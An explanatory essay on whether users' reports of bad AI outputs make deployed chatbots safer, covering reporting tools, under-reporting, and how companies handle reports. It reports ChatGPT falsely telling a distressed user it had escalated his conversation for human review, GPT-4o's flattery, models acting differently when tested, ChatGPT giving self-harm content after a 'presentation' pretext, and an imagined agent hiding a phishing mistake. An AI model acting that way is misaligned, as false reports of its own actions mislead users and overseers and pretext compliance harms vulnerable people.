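# Does reporting bad AI outputs make deployed AI systems safer?

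## What a user report is and what is claimed for it

A user report is a message from a user of an AI system saying that a particular output or behaviour was bad. Companies that run chatbots, voice assistants and AI search features invite these reports through buttons under each answer, web forms and email addresses. People also post complaints in public, where the company may not see them. Inviting feedback is now common. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with features that generate text or images, and found a way to give feedback in 32 of them.

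In March 2026 a Reddit user asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, how to get black mould off a washing machine. According to the news site TechIssuesToday, Alexa said to clean the gasket "with white vinegar, chlorine bleach, baking soda, and dish soap". Mixing vinegar and bleach can release chlorine gas, which irritates the lungs and can kill at high concentrations. The user posted the answer on Reddit and asked how to report it. Anyone who gets an answer like that has a few options, and each gives the company different information.

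Amazon learns almost nothing when a user closes the app. Some companies use automated monitoring to look for problems without waiting for a complaint. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes tools that check users' messages to ChatGPT and its replies for harmful content. But such a tool would probably have trouble catching a cleaning tip with one wrong conjunction in it.

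Arguing with the assistant is not a report either, though it can feel like one. A reporter for WAKA's *What The Tech*, a local television feature, got similar advice from Alexa Plus and pointed out the danger. The assistant apologized, then made the same risky suggestion when he asked again from a different account. ChatGPT retracted a vinegar-and-bleach recipe just as readily for the user in Futurism's *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar*. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes a worse case, based on Adler's reading of the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had fed for nearly a month. When Brooks typed that OpenAI needed to know about this, ChatGPT answered that it would escalate the conversation internally, which Adler counts among its false promises.

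A thumbs-down reaches the company, but how much other information is sent with it varies. In Alexa's app, the button sits next to the exchange in the voice history, so Amazon can learn which answer displeased someone, but not whether it was dangerous or only uninteresting. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, stores the related conversation when a user rates an answer, according to its terms of service, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Feedback License Grant*. In ChatGPT, the click can lead to a menu, where OpenAI directs people with a serious complaint to "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern". Not everyone will look there. When Frik and colleagues gave 13 eBay users a prototype feedback tool and an imaginary problem to report, some of those with a serious problem at first passed over the thumbs, especially if they thought the thumbs were for voting.

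Users can explain in a form or an email what happened and why it matters. OpenAI collects links and explanations through its web form, *Report Content*, and warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. The sender should get an acknowledgement. On its help page *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic asks people to email safety issues with enough detail for staff to replicate them.

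The Reddit user posted publicly. A screenshot may omit the account, the software version and the rest of the conversation, which can make the answer hard for the company to trace. But a public post lets other people discuss the answer. Some in the thread thought Alexa was only listing options, while others replied that "and" means combine. After the press covered the story, Amazon said it had stopped Alexa from using the article behind the answer, according to Android Authority (2026). A report can establish that an answer was bad without establishing the cause. In this case, Android Authority blamed the article's wording, while TechIssuesToday found that the article gave bleach and vinegar as separate methods and that Alexa had combined them.

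### Reports, ratings, flaws and incidents

A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with no description of what was wrong. It becomes a user report when the user adds a category or a comment. The distinction depends partly on what the company does with the rating. In an older help page, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, Anthropic told users that the thumbs-down was the way to report harmful content to its Trust and Safety team.

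*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines a "flaw" as a condition or behaviour of an AI system that can break a stated or implied policy on safety, security or similar matters, whether or not harm has followed. An "incident" is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. If Alexa tends to merge separate cleaning methods into one sentence, that tendency is a flaw, and it leads to an incident when someone follows the sentence and breathes the resulting gas. An answer that hurts nobody counts as an incident only if giving it broke a policy.

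Three borderline examples show how far these categories come apart:

- *A wrong date.* A chatbot that puts a battle in the wrong year has made an error worth reporting, but it is a stretch to call it a safety matter. Put the same kind of error into a filing deadline or a medication schedule and it can hurt someone. The user often knows which of these it is, and the company, looking at a thumbs-down, often does not.
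- *A rude refusal.* Someone asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take and gets a lecture instead of an answer. Declining may be exactly what the developer intended, in which case the report is a complaint about policy. It may also be a safeguard firing in the wrong place. Anthropic asks to hear about this too, inviting reports of safety mechanisms that cause problems for users.
- *A correct answer the user dislikes.* A person who hears that their business plan loses money may press thumbs-down. The rating is real and so is the annoyance, but there is no flaw. A developer that "fixed" it would be teaching the model sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of truth or their own good.

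Microsoft's guidance for product designers addresses the last of these problems in *Pattern 15C*, "Reporting inappropriate content", which briefly describes how to build a reporting feature. Designers should put a flag on each item the system produces, so that it is clear which output a complaint concerns. They can collect a yes-or-no flag, a choice from a list of reasons, or free text, which they need a process for interpreting. They should also consider giving priority to flags on inappropriate content and telling users that their feedback arrived and what will happen to it.

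Microsoft also warns in the pattern that complaints can reflect prejudice. For example, some people might flag a picture of a same-sex couple as offensive. The company therefore needs a policy for acting on reports and cannot simply do what users ask. Most of the listed pitfalls involve confusion, such as users not knowing that they can give feedback or what the options mean, but one involves safety, because stopping to report a bad output while driving can be dangerous. Frik and colleagues find Microsoft's advice too vague to build from, because the guidelines list ways a feedback tool can confuse people without showing which designs prevent the confusion.

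### Why a tested system can still surprise its makers

Developers test models before release, and the case for user reports rests on what those tests miss. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's process in unusual detail. Staff run the new model through fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced employees also talk to it at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations cover malicious use and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For the most capable models or risky new products, people inside and outside the company try to make the system fail, which is called red teaming. Finally, the company gives a small number of users the new version in an A/B test and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users.

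An update to GPT-4o went through this process in April 2025. The fixed tests looked good and the trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days after the release. No test in the release process had measured sycophancy, and OpenAI concluded that "our evals won't catch everything". The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than OpenAI had allowed for.

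Better tests would have caught that fault, and OpenAI promised to add them. But people can only write tests for problems they have thought of, and people use a popular chatbot in situations that nobody on the staff has imagined. A newer problem is that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert review of the evidence. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the same review, says that tests before release do not always predict behaviour in the real world.

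### The argument in five premises

The claim that reporting bad outputs is meaningful collective safety work needs all of the following to be true, at least for some important class of failures:

1. Users meet failures that testing before release misses.
2. Enough of them report what they meet.
3. Someone with influence over the system reads the reports and combines them.
4. The reports lead to fixes that would otherwise come later or never.
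5. The fixes reduce harm, at a fair cost to the people who report.

Few people dispute that users encounter failures that testing missed, and OpenAI acknowledges this. How many reports are enough to show a problem depends on the failure. One clear post may be enough for a recipe that produces chlorine gas, since anyone can check the chemistry. It takes more reports to show that a medical note-taking tool makes slightly more mistakes with one kind of prescription, because each doctor sees only one or two mistakes and has no reason to suspect a pattern.

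Longpre and colleagues are most pessimistic about the middle of the argument. "Flaw reporting for AI is not working at present", they write, after comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. They say that people do not file reports, leave out critical information, or send reports where they never reach the right party. Their evidence comes mostly from researchers and organisations that handle reports, so it applies less to the ordinary thumbs-down. Still, if experienced researchers cannot work out where to send a report, other users probably cannot either.

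Showing that reports led to an earlier fix is the hardest part, because it requires knowing what the company would have done without them. Amazon acted on the Alexa answer after a Reddit post and press coverage. Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon was already working on a fix because of earlier thumbs-downs, or whether it would have found the problem by itself. Developers' own accounts of particular faults, including those Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026, are the best available evidence on this point.

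A fix can be real but small, as when blocking one article stops one bad answer. The WAKA reporter's version of the answer was worded differently, with bleach and water first and then vinegar and a wire brush for stubborn mould, which suggests a weakness that removing a single source may not fix.

### What would count as success

From here on, "meaningful" means that reports change what gets fixed, or when, so moving a known problem up the queue counts. A thank-you message or a user's sense of having been heard doesn't count, though both may encourage people to report again.

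"Collective" means that the value lies in the sum of the reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) reason in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that many similar bad experiences may point to a problem with the system, even though one person's need not. Some reports are valuable on their own. Anthropic has a separate form for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, and a single well-documented submission there could be very valuable. Such reporting is closer to security research than to a habit spread over millions of people. The Alexa post falls somewhere in between, because one person found the problem and many others drew attention to it.

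"Safety work" can mean preventing injury, abuse or serious misuse, or, more broadly, addressing any unreliable behaviour, including wrong dates. The broader meaning makes the claim much easier to defend, perhaps too easy. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on the engineering discipline of system safety to argue that reliability and safety are different. A facial recognition system can work perfectly for someone who uses it to persecute people. An unreliable weather forecast need not endanger a flight, because pilots train for sudden changes and get new measurements on the way. On that view, a thousand reports of wrong dates could make a chatbot more accurate without making anyone safer. Conversely, a report that changes no model could count as safety work if it led a company to add a warning or withdraw a feature.

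### Who holds what

Developers ask for reports and say they help. OpenAI tells people who fill in its form that their assistance helps it take the right action, and Anthropic says it welcomes safety reports to make its models less harmful. Researchers such as Dai and Longpre agree that users see things developers cannot, and want more than a way to report to one company. They want organisations to share reports with each other, or public systems to gather many people's experiences of one product and act on the pattern.

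Critics worry that asking for reports shifts responsibility onto users. Dobbe thinks that it is often unrealistic to expect lay users to spot a malfunction in time to prevent harm, and that they should not be given that job in safety-critical settings. Others object that reporting is unpaid work. Users who do report may also get little in return. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companion apps, a few participants tried to report harmful experiences and met deflection, blame or silence. These cases are too few to show how common such responses are.

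In two 2026 studies, respondents generally held AI companies more responsible than users for addressing AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave median ratings of "highly" or "primarily" responsible to developers of general-purpose AI for nearly all of 24 risks, and at most "moderately" responsible to users. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* found that 48.9% of participants named regulators and government bodies as responsible, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named end users. These findings don't count against reporting itself, because a user who reports a problem doesn't take over responsibility for fixing it, and the company still has to investigate.

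## Which failures users notice and report

### What users can see that testers cannot

One product team spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After the release, the team learned that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, use the case to show how a thorough test can miss a problem that a user with the right background would spot at once. Testers may lack that background. Google Translate, for example, turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people from certain countries, such as Lebanon, and a tester who reads no Persian would have seen nothing wrong with the English.

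Shen and colleagues gathered 15 cases from the news and social media in which people came across harmful behaviour in a product during normal use. They studied four in depth: two about Twitter's photo cropping, one about Yelp's review filtering and one about Booking.com's hotel ratings. In the best-known case, Twitter users suspected that the cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones. They tested it on their own photographs and posted evidence for and against this. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it.

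These cases show that users can find such problems, but not how often they do, because the researchers started from cases that were already famous. Some of the "everyday" users were also experts. Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, was doing a casual Google search when she saw an advert linking her name to an arrest record.

For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to look for harmful behaviour in algorithmic systems. Participants first searched Google Images while describing their thoughts aloud, then kept a diary for 14 days of problems in any system they used. Some later discussed the results in group workshops. The diaries produced 160 reports with supporting evidence, covering subjects including race, age, disability and religion. Participants' own experiences of prejudice tended to guide where they looked, and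 the group discussions helped them work out what they had found. Because the researchers asked them to look and paid them $5 a report, up to $30, the study is better evidence of what motivated people can find than of what they would report unprompted.

In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for auditing a whole system, a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) identifies the model as Perspective API. A full audit would normally require each person to label thousands of comments. With the tool, each participant labelled a small number. The tool then predicted how that person would label the rest and highlighted topics on which the person's views differed from the model's scores. Participants found problems that expert audits had already identified, and some that had received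 less attention. For instance, the model missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that are now used by the communities they once targeted.

All three studies predate today's chatbots, and some of what made users effective at finding failures may not apply to them. Anyone could upload the same photograph to Twitter and see how the software cropped it. A chatbot conversation is private, and the answer can depend on the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, so a second user who tries to reproduce a bad answer may get a good one. The case for relying on users to notice failures is probably stronger with chatbots, though, because people use them for a much wider range of problems than a photo-cropping tool.

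### What people complain about

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, examined what people wrote about seven chatbots on Reddit between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025. After filtering, they had 4,438 top-ranking posts and 48,797 comments from 51 forums. They used a language model to sort the complaints into seven categories from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency. The model's categories matched the researchers' own labels for 87% of a sample of 200.

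| Category | Share of risks mentioned | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.4% | Testimony prepared with ChatGPT cites articles that do not exist |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.4% | A confusing design makes it hard to find and open Gemini |
| Secure and resilient | 9.3% | A user gets round DeepSeek's safeguards with little effort |
| Safe | 6.4% | ChatGPT recommends turning off a website's security protection |
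| Fair | 4.5% | ChatGPT implies that a cancer patient's diet and exercise were to blame |
| Privacy-enhanced | 3.9% | A user cannot get Gemini to delete stored information |
| Explainable and interpretable | 1.2% | A chatbot gives an answer without showing how it got there |

The percentages measure what people talk about, which may be very different from how often each failure occurs. Li and colleagues suggest that users mostly raise problems that are obvious in daily use, such as factual errors and service interruptions. More than 6.4% of the complaints may matter for safety, since an invented fact about a drug dose could fall under reliability.

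Collecting top-ranking posts also biases the sample towards complaints that other readers enjoy. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about the flattering GPT-4o update, which affected all kinds of users and produced funny or alarming screenshots. An equally serious fault could get no attention if it affected a small group and produced dull screenshots.

### Failures that reports tend to miss

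People seldom complain about flattery they enjoy. Someone who describes a family quarrel to a chatbot and hears that everyone else was in the wrong may well leave pleased, and will probably rate the answer highly if they rate it at all. A few people do notice the flattery. One Reddit user in the study by Li and colleagues complained that ChatGPT helps people "justify maladaptive behaviors", and another, who has ADHD, noticed that chatbots never questioned the user's belief that they couldn't do something. The GPT-4o update drew complaints partly because its flattery was so crude, and a subtler version might have lasted longer.

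Users also can't report errors that they don't recognise. When one Reddit user was debugging a website, ChatGPT suggested turning off a browser protection across the whole site, without warning that this protection stops malicious websites from stealing data. This user recognised the danger, but a beginner could have followed the advice, seen the bug disappear and clicked thumbs-up. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 regular chatbot users for *Feedback by Design* and identified difficulty in checking answers as one of four barriers to feedback. The problem is less serious when many people get the same bad advice, because one expert among them can report it.

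Someone who asks for harmful help has no reason to complain about getting it. A fraudster who wants a convincing fake bank email is more likely to press thumbs-down when the chatbot refuses than when it complies. On Reddit, one person praised the model Mistral as "very uncensored", and another found it hilarious how easily DeepSeek would produce something offensive. A safety team might call both behaviors failures, but neither user seems to have wanted them fixed. Automated monitoring is more likely than user reports to catch such answers.

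Sometimes the person harmed is outside the conversation. When a student hands in a chatbot's essay, the student gets what they wanted, but classmates who wrote their own essays may lose out. Those classmates never saw the chatbot's answer and have no button for reporting it. One student on Reddit wrote that seeing others get the same grade for no effort "made me want that too". Dai and colleagues would open reporting to anyone a system affects, which could include the families of ChatGPT users, or patients whose doctors use AI to take notes. Even then, an outsider would have to know that AI was involved, and would usually have no transcript to send.

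AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing and sending emails on a user's behalf, can also fail without the user seeing it. Li and colleagues mention in passing that an agent could expose private data by clicking on a phishing link. Suppose an agent booking a hotel follows such a link, enters the user's card details on the fake site, gets an error message, and then books the room on a real site. The user sees a confirmed booking and is satisfied. If someone misuses the card a month later, the user has little reason to suspect the agent. A log of the agent's actions would contain the evidence, but the user would have to read it and recognise the fake address.

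### How often people report

No developer of a major public chatbot appears to publish the share of answers that users rate or report. The headline figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for data and the company's reports of child sexual exploitation, but not user reports or ratings. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to a separate spreadsheet for the number of notices alleging that content broke the law or the company's rules. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions user reporting in its overview but gives no figures there, and also leaves the data to separate files. A count of notices wouldn't be enough to calculate the reporting rate, which also depends on how many failures users noticed but didn't report.

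The best available measurement of how often users give feedback comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which studied nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google software developers and an AI coding assistant. The developers could give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and gave ratings in about 2% of conversations.

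The developers expressed opinions much more often in their messages to the assistant than by clicking a rating. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the feeling in each follow-up message, and it rated about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, or some 2,900 turns in total. Only 32 of those, about 1%, also had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is a rough guide to how seldom people click when they have an opinion, because these were Google employees using an internal tool and most of their annoyance was presumably about code that didn't work. They might have made more effort to report something dangerous.

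Users often don't give feedback in the conversation either. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found written feedback in only about 4% of them, much of it as vague as "wrong". Praise is rarer still, making up 1.25% of user messages in the conversations analysed for *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), perhaps because satisfied users often just leave.

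Researchers have studied under-reporting for longer in medicine than in AI. Doctors can report bad drug reactions to a regional or national system, but the system's records don't show how many reactions went unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, therefore reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions, for example in hospitals, and compared the number they found with the number reported. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

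Serious reactions were not reliably reported much more often. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 80% for the more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions, but in hospitals it was 95% even for the serious ones. In 19 studies that each followed a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%. Doctors have training and a professional reason to report, and most chatbot users have neither, so chatbot users are unlikely to report a larger share of the failures they see.

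### From failures to reports: an invented example

Suppose that a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and that 1 in 10,000 goes badly in some particular way. Users notice 20% of these failures, and they report 1% of those they notice. All of these numbers are invented, although the last is close to the figure from Google. The number of reports is the product of the four:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 20% × 1% = 2 reports a day

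There are 1,000 failures a day, users notice 200 of them, and the company receives reports of two. The 94% underreporting figure from medicine includes both reactions that doctors missed and reactions that they noticed but did not report, so it should be compared with the share of all 1,000 failures that go unreported. If users reported 6% of the 1,000 failures, the company would get 60 reports a day.

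Doubling any factor in the formula doubles the number of reports, but the factors differ in how far anyone can raise them and in what happens when one is very small. The table shows what changes if users notice only 1 failure in 1,000, as they might with bad security advice.

| Scenario | Failures a day | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users notice 20% and report 1% of those | 1,000 | 200 | 2 a day |
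| Users notice 20% and report 5% of those | 1,000 | 200 | 10 a day |
| Users notice 0.1% and report 1% of those | 1,000 | 1 | 1 every 100 days |
| Users notice 0.1% and report 5% of those | 1,000 | 1 | 1 every 20 days |
| Users notice 0.1% and report all of those | 1,000 | 1 | 1 a day |

A better button might increase reporting fivefold. The company would then get ten reports a day of the failure that people often notice, but would still wait almost three weeks for each report of the one they rarely notice. About 20,000 conversations would go wrong during each wait. Even if everyone who noticed this second failure reported it, 999 of each day's 1,000 cases would go unreported, because users can't report what they don't notice. The share of failures that users notice therefore matters more here than the reporting form, and the company would do better to help users check answers or to look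 for the failure directly.

If nearly all the people who notice bad security advice are security engineers, the company needs to make reporting worthwhile for them rather than persuade millions of users to report more often.

### Who reports and who stays silent

There is little direct evidence on which chatbot users send reports. People who rate Claude's answers are self-selected and may be more likely to rate an answer when it is notably good or bad, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with the chatbot. A fault that makes many answers slightly worse could therefore be hard to see in the ratings.

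Language and age probably affect which failures get reported. Li and colleagues warn that Reddit may under-represent older people and those who don't speak English. Speakers of other languages may be the only people able to notice certain failures, as with the Persian condolences. No one who volunteered for the 2022 study by DeVos and colleagues described themselves as very conservative, and the team recruited half as many men as women even though it invited every man who completed its questionnaire. The researchers suspected that people who had experienced bias cared more about it. Such people may be especially good at finding bias, but a company that relied on volunteers could miss problems that affect everyone else.

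Research on patients who report drug side effects offers more clues. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. In the three that found a link with education, better-educated people were more likely to report. Older people reported more in two studies, and younger people in one. The most common reason for not reporting was ignorance, which included failing to recognise a reaction and not knowing that patients could report one. Some patients assumed that the serious side effects of any drug on the market were already well known. Others thought that reporting took too much time, or had heard nothing back about earlier reports. Chatbot users could plausibly give the same reasons, and some of the Reddit users complained that support staff for Gemini, Mistral and Claude had not answered them.

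Distress can keep the people with the most to report from reporting it. Allan Brooks was delusional for weeks before he tried to alert OpenAI, and someone in a similar state may see the chatbot as the only one who understands them. Emotional dependence can also change what users complain about. One Reddit user compared an update to watching a friend being "slowly lobotomized". A company that treated this only as a complaint about the update would miss a second problem, the user's attachment to the chatbot.

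### How the button or form changes what arrives

Developers can influence some of this through design. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate of ratings at Google to people's reluctance to interrupt their work, which is a reason to offer a one-click button. But a single click gives developers little information about what went wrong, while a detailed form is hardest to complete for people who are busy, upset or unsure of the language.

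Helping users word their feedback may ease the trade-off. Sharma and colleagues built a chatbot interface with six features that help people give feedback, and asked 20 participants to complete tasks with both this interface and the ordinary ChatGPT one. Participants gave more frequent and higher-quality feedback with the new interface. The study was small, and its participants were trying to improve the answer in front of them, so it is uncertain whether the same features would produce more safety reports.

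Companies also choose whether users can see each other's complaints. Shen and colleagues found that Booking.com's users, who had few ways to talk to each other on the site, mostly investigated its ratings alone. Twitter's users could repeat each other's tests and argue about the results. Chatbot feedback buttons are more like Booking.com, because someone who presses thumbs-down can't tell whether other people got the same answer.

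## What happens to a report inside the company

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all explain how to report a bad answer, but they say much less about what they do with the report. None of them appears to publish its rules for triage (sorting reports by urgency, kind and credibility before anyone investigates) or how often a report about an answer leads to a change in the model. Their help pages describe part of the process, and campaigners and one persistent user have learned a little more by sending reports to OpenAI and waiting for a reply.

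### Who receives the report

Besides the thumbs-down menu in ChatGPT, OpenAI has separate routes for reporting adverts, conversations that people share by link, and GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build. Users can report a single conversation with a GPT or the GPT itself. OpenAI says it reviews reports of problematic content with "a combination of automated systems and a trained team of experts". It doesn't say how large the team is, or whether a person reads every report or only those that software selects.

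In *Report a concern*, Anthropic tells Australian users that pressing thumbs-down on one of Claude's answers "will begin the reporting process", but it doesn't describe what happens next. The company used to name its Trust and Safety team as the recipient of reports. In its current instructions, it gives an email address for safety problems and a form for content that breaks its usage policies or local law, without saying who reads the submissions. Anthropic says that, after a warning, it may stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones.

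Google puts a "Bad response" button under each answer from its chatbot, Gemini. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, users can then choose a reason such as "Offensive / Unsafe", add a comment and include files they had uploaded. They have to be signed in. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can't add comments, so they can't explain in their own words what was wrong with an answer. Google says that specially trained teams review the feedback and that the law sometimes requires human review, but it doesn't say how soon the teams read the feedback.

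### What a reviewer can do about it

Much of this process resembles content moderation on social media, where companies take down harmful posts. The EU's main law on online services requires OpenAI to let people report illegal content. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains how the company complies, and says a report can lead to "content removal, restriction, or other appropriate action". When OpenAI's automated tools find a problem, the company can warn the user, block the prompt, stop the user from sharing the chat or, in rare cases, ban the account. It can also stop distributing a GPT, whose builder can then fix it or appeal.

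These remedies make sense when someone has made harmful content and is spreading it, but they are less useful when the model produced the harmful text in a private conversation. Removing a chlorine gas recipe from one person's chat history protects nobody else, because the model may write the same recipe for another user.

In the letter accompanying its EU figures for 2025, OpenAI gives some detail about how it judges reports. Reviewers check the content against the law and OpenAI's terms. If it breaks a different rule from the one the user selected, they act on the rule it breaks. If it breaks none, they close the report without further action.

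Suppose ChatGPT gave a user Alexa's tip about vinegar and bleach, and the user reported it through the EU form. Bad cleaning advice probably isn't illegal, and a company's terms are mostly rules for its users, so a reviewer could follow the procedure correctly and close the report while the flaw stayed in the model. The letter covers only formal notices, so OpenAI may treat a thumbs-down on the same answer differently.

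One of OpenAI's reporting routes can affect the model's behaviour. The company says its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, and may apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable sources. This is close to what Amazon did with the article about mould, and it probably helps only when the mistake comes from the web page.

Google says it uses feedback on Gemini to detect and avoid unsafe requests and responses in future, and Anthropic says it may use ratings for research and to train its models. Both statements describe the use of feedback in general, so a user can't tell from them whether anyone will investigate a particular answer.

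### Whether the user hears back

OpenAI makes a few promises about replying to reports, and they vary by country. On its general page, *Transparency & content moderation*, the company says it responds to user reports about content that breaks its rules and will tell people, "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action because of their report. In Britain, it aims to review reports within 10 business days and follows up only if it needs more information or has some to share, according to its *UK Online Safety Act* page. In *The Australian Online Safety Act*, the company promises to acknowledge complaints that OpenAI itself is breaking that law.

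Neither Anthropic nor Google mentions replying to the user in its instructions for reporting a bad answer. Privacy may be part of the reason. Anthropic separates a rating from the user's identity before using it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback separate from the user's account. This protects the user but presumably makes it harder for a reviewer to write back and ask what happened next.

For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI responds to reports. Its researchers created an account for an invented 13-year-old girl called Mimi and used a VPN to make her appear to be in Ireland. On 16 September 2025 they held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. In some cases ChatGPT complied only after they said the material was for a presentation.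 Its responses included fictional suicide notes and instructions for keeping to a very low-calorie diet.

The next day the researchers reported the 20 answers they considered most harmful. They submitted each one separately through OpenAI's web form and chose "Violence and self-harm" as the reason. Then they watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI sent one reply, seven days after the reports. OpenAI didn't say which report it was answering or whether the model would change, and gave her no way to take the matter further.

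CCDH counts this as 19 unanswered reports, but a reviewer could have treated 20 complaints from one account, on one day, about two conversations as a single case, and OpenAI may have meant its reply to cover all of them. The test also involved only one account at one company. The lack of replies doesn't show that nobody acted, since a reviewer could have passed the conversations to the people who train the model without replying. Asking ChatGPT the same questions a few months later would have been better evidence about safety than counting replies, although OpenAI might have changed the answers for reasons unrelated to the reports.

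OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to CCDH's findings, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test. The missing replies matter even if OpenAI acted on the reports. In the research on drug side effects, some patients said hearing nothing back was a reason not to report again. A real teenager who sent 20 reports and got one vague email might reasonably give up too.

If OpenAI did fail to answer, that would not be unusual. The DSA requires companies to promptly tell people what they decided about their report and how to challenge the decision. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* compares independent audits of services under the law. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the audit reports, more than for any other duty.

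More evidence about OpenAI may come from the same kind of audit. The European Commission was still considering whether to put ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules when CCDH published its test, according to Brandstätter's *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (2025). The Commission put ChatGPT under those rules on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. However, the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so auditors may not examine every kind of answer that people report.

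### The report that Allan Brooks tried to make

CCDH's researchers knew which form to use, but Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced for weeks, began by asking ChatGPT itself to report what had happened. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole transcript, which is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined.

When Brooks questioned ChatGPT's false promise to escalate the conversation, ChatGPT said that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had triggered another one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether automatic systems have flagged one.

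Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT had lacked the ability to send reports to the company. Yet in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), he says the chatbot was so adamant that he wondered whether OpenAI had added it. Someone without his background would have had little reason to doubt the claim. False confirmation can be worse than no reply, because a user who believes OpenAI already has the report may not send one. Adler mentions another distressed user who thought his messages to ChatGPT were reaching OpenAI's executives.

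Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support desk. He said ChatGPT had told him the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency about security holes. He added that the experience had severely affected him psychologically and that others might be less lucky, and he offered full transcripts.

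After some automated messages, OpenAI sent Brooks a personal reply that explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for Trust and Safety or the legal team. The next reply was a generic message about chatbots making things up, which advised him to press thumbs-down on incorrect or otherwise problematic answers. He wrote again with files of excerpts, but OpenAI still didn't engage with the details.

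Brooks gave the support desk nearly everything that a thumbs-down leaves out, but it told him to use the thumbs-down. Staff most likely matched his complaint to the nearest standard answer, since a support desk mostly handles questions about settings and accounts. Adler has some sympathy for the staff, because OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions and many support workers aren't equipped to help someone in crisis. But they only needed to recognise that the message belonged with another team.

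OpenAI also had software that might have detected the problem without Brooks's report. When Adler analysed the transcript with the company's own safety tools, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. He told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, that could detect ChatGPT validating Brooks too much. But he said their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", meaning that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone to act on it.

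Flagging a conversation already known to have gone badly is easier than finding it among millions of others. If the same classifiers also flag a lot of harmless encouragement, reviewers would need a way to choose which flags to read. Even so, a flag and a detailed complaint about the same conversation would be much stronger evidence together than either alone. OpenAI could have had both in Brooks's case, but the complaint stayed with the support desk.

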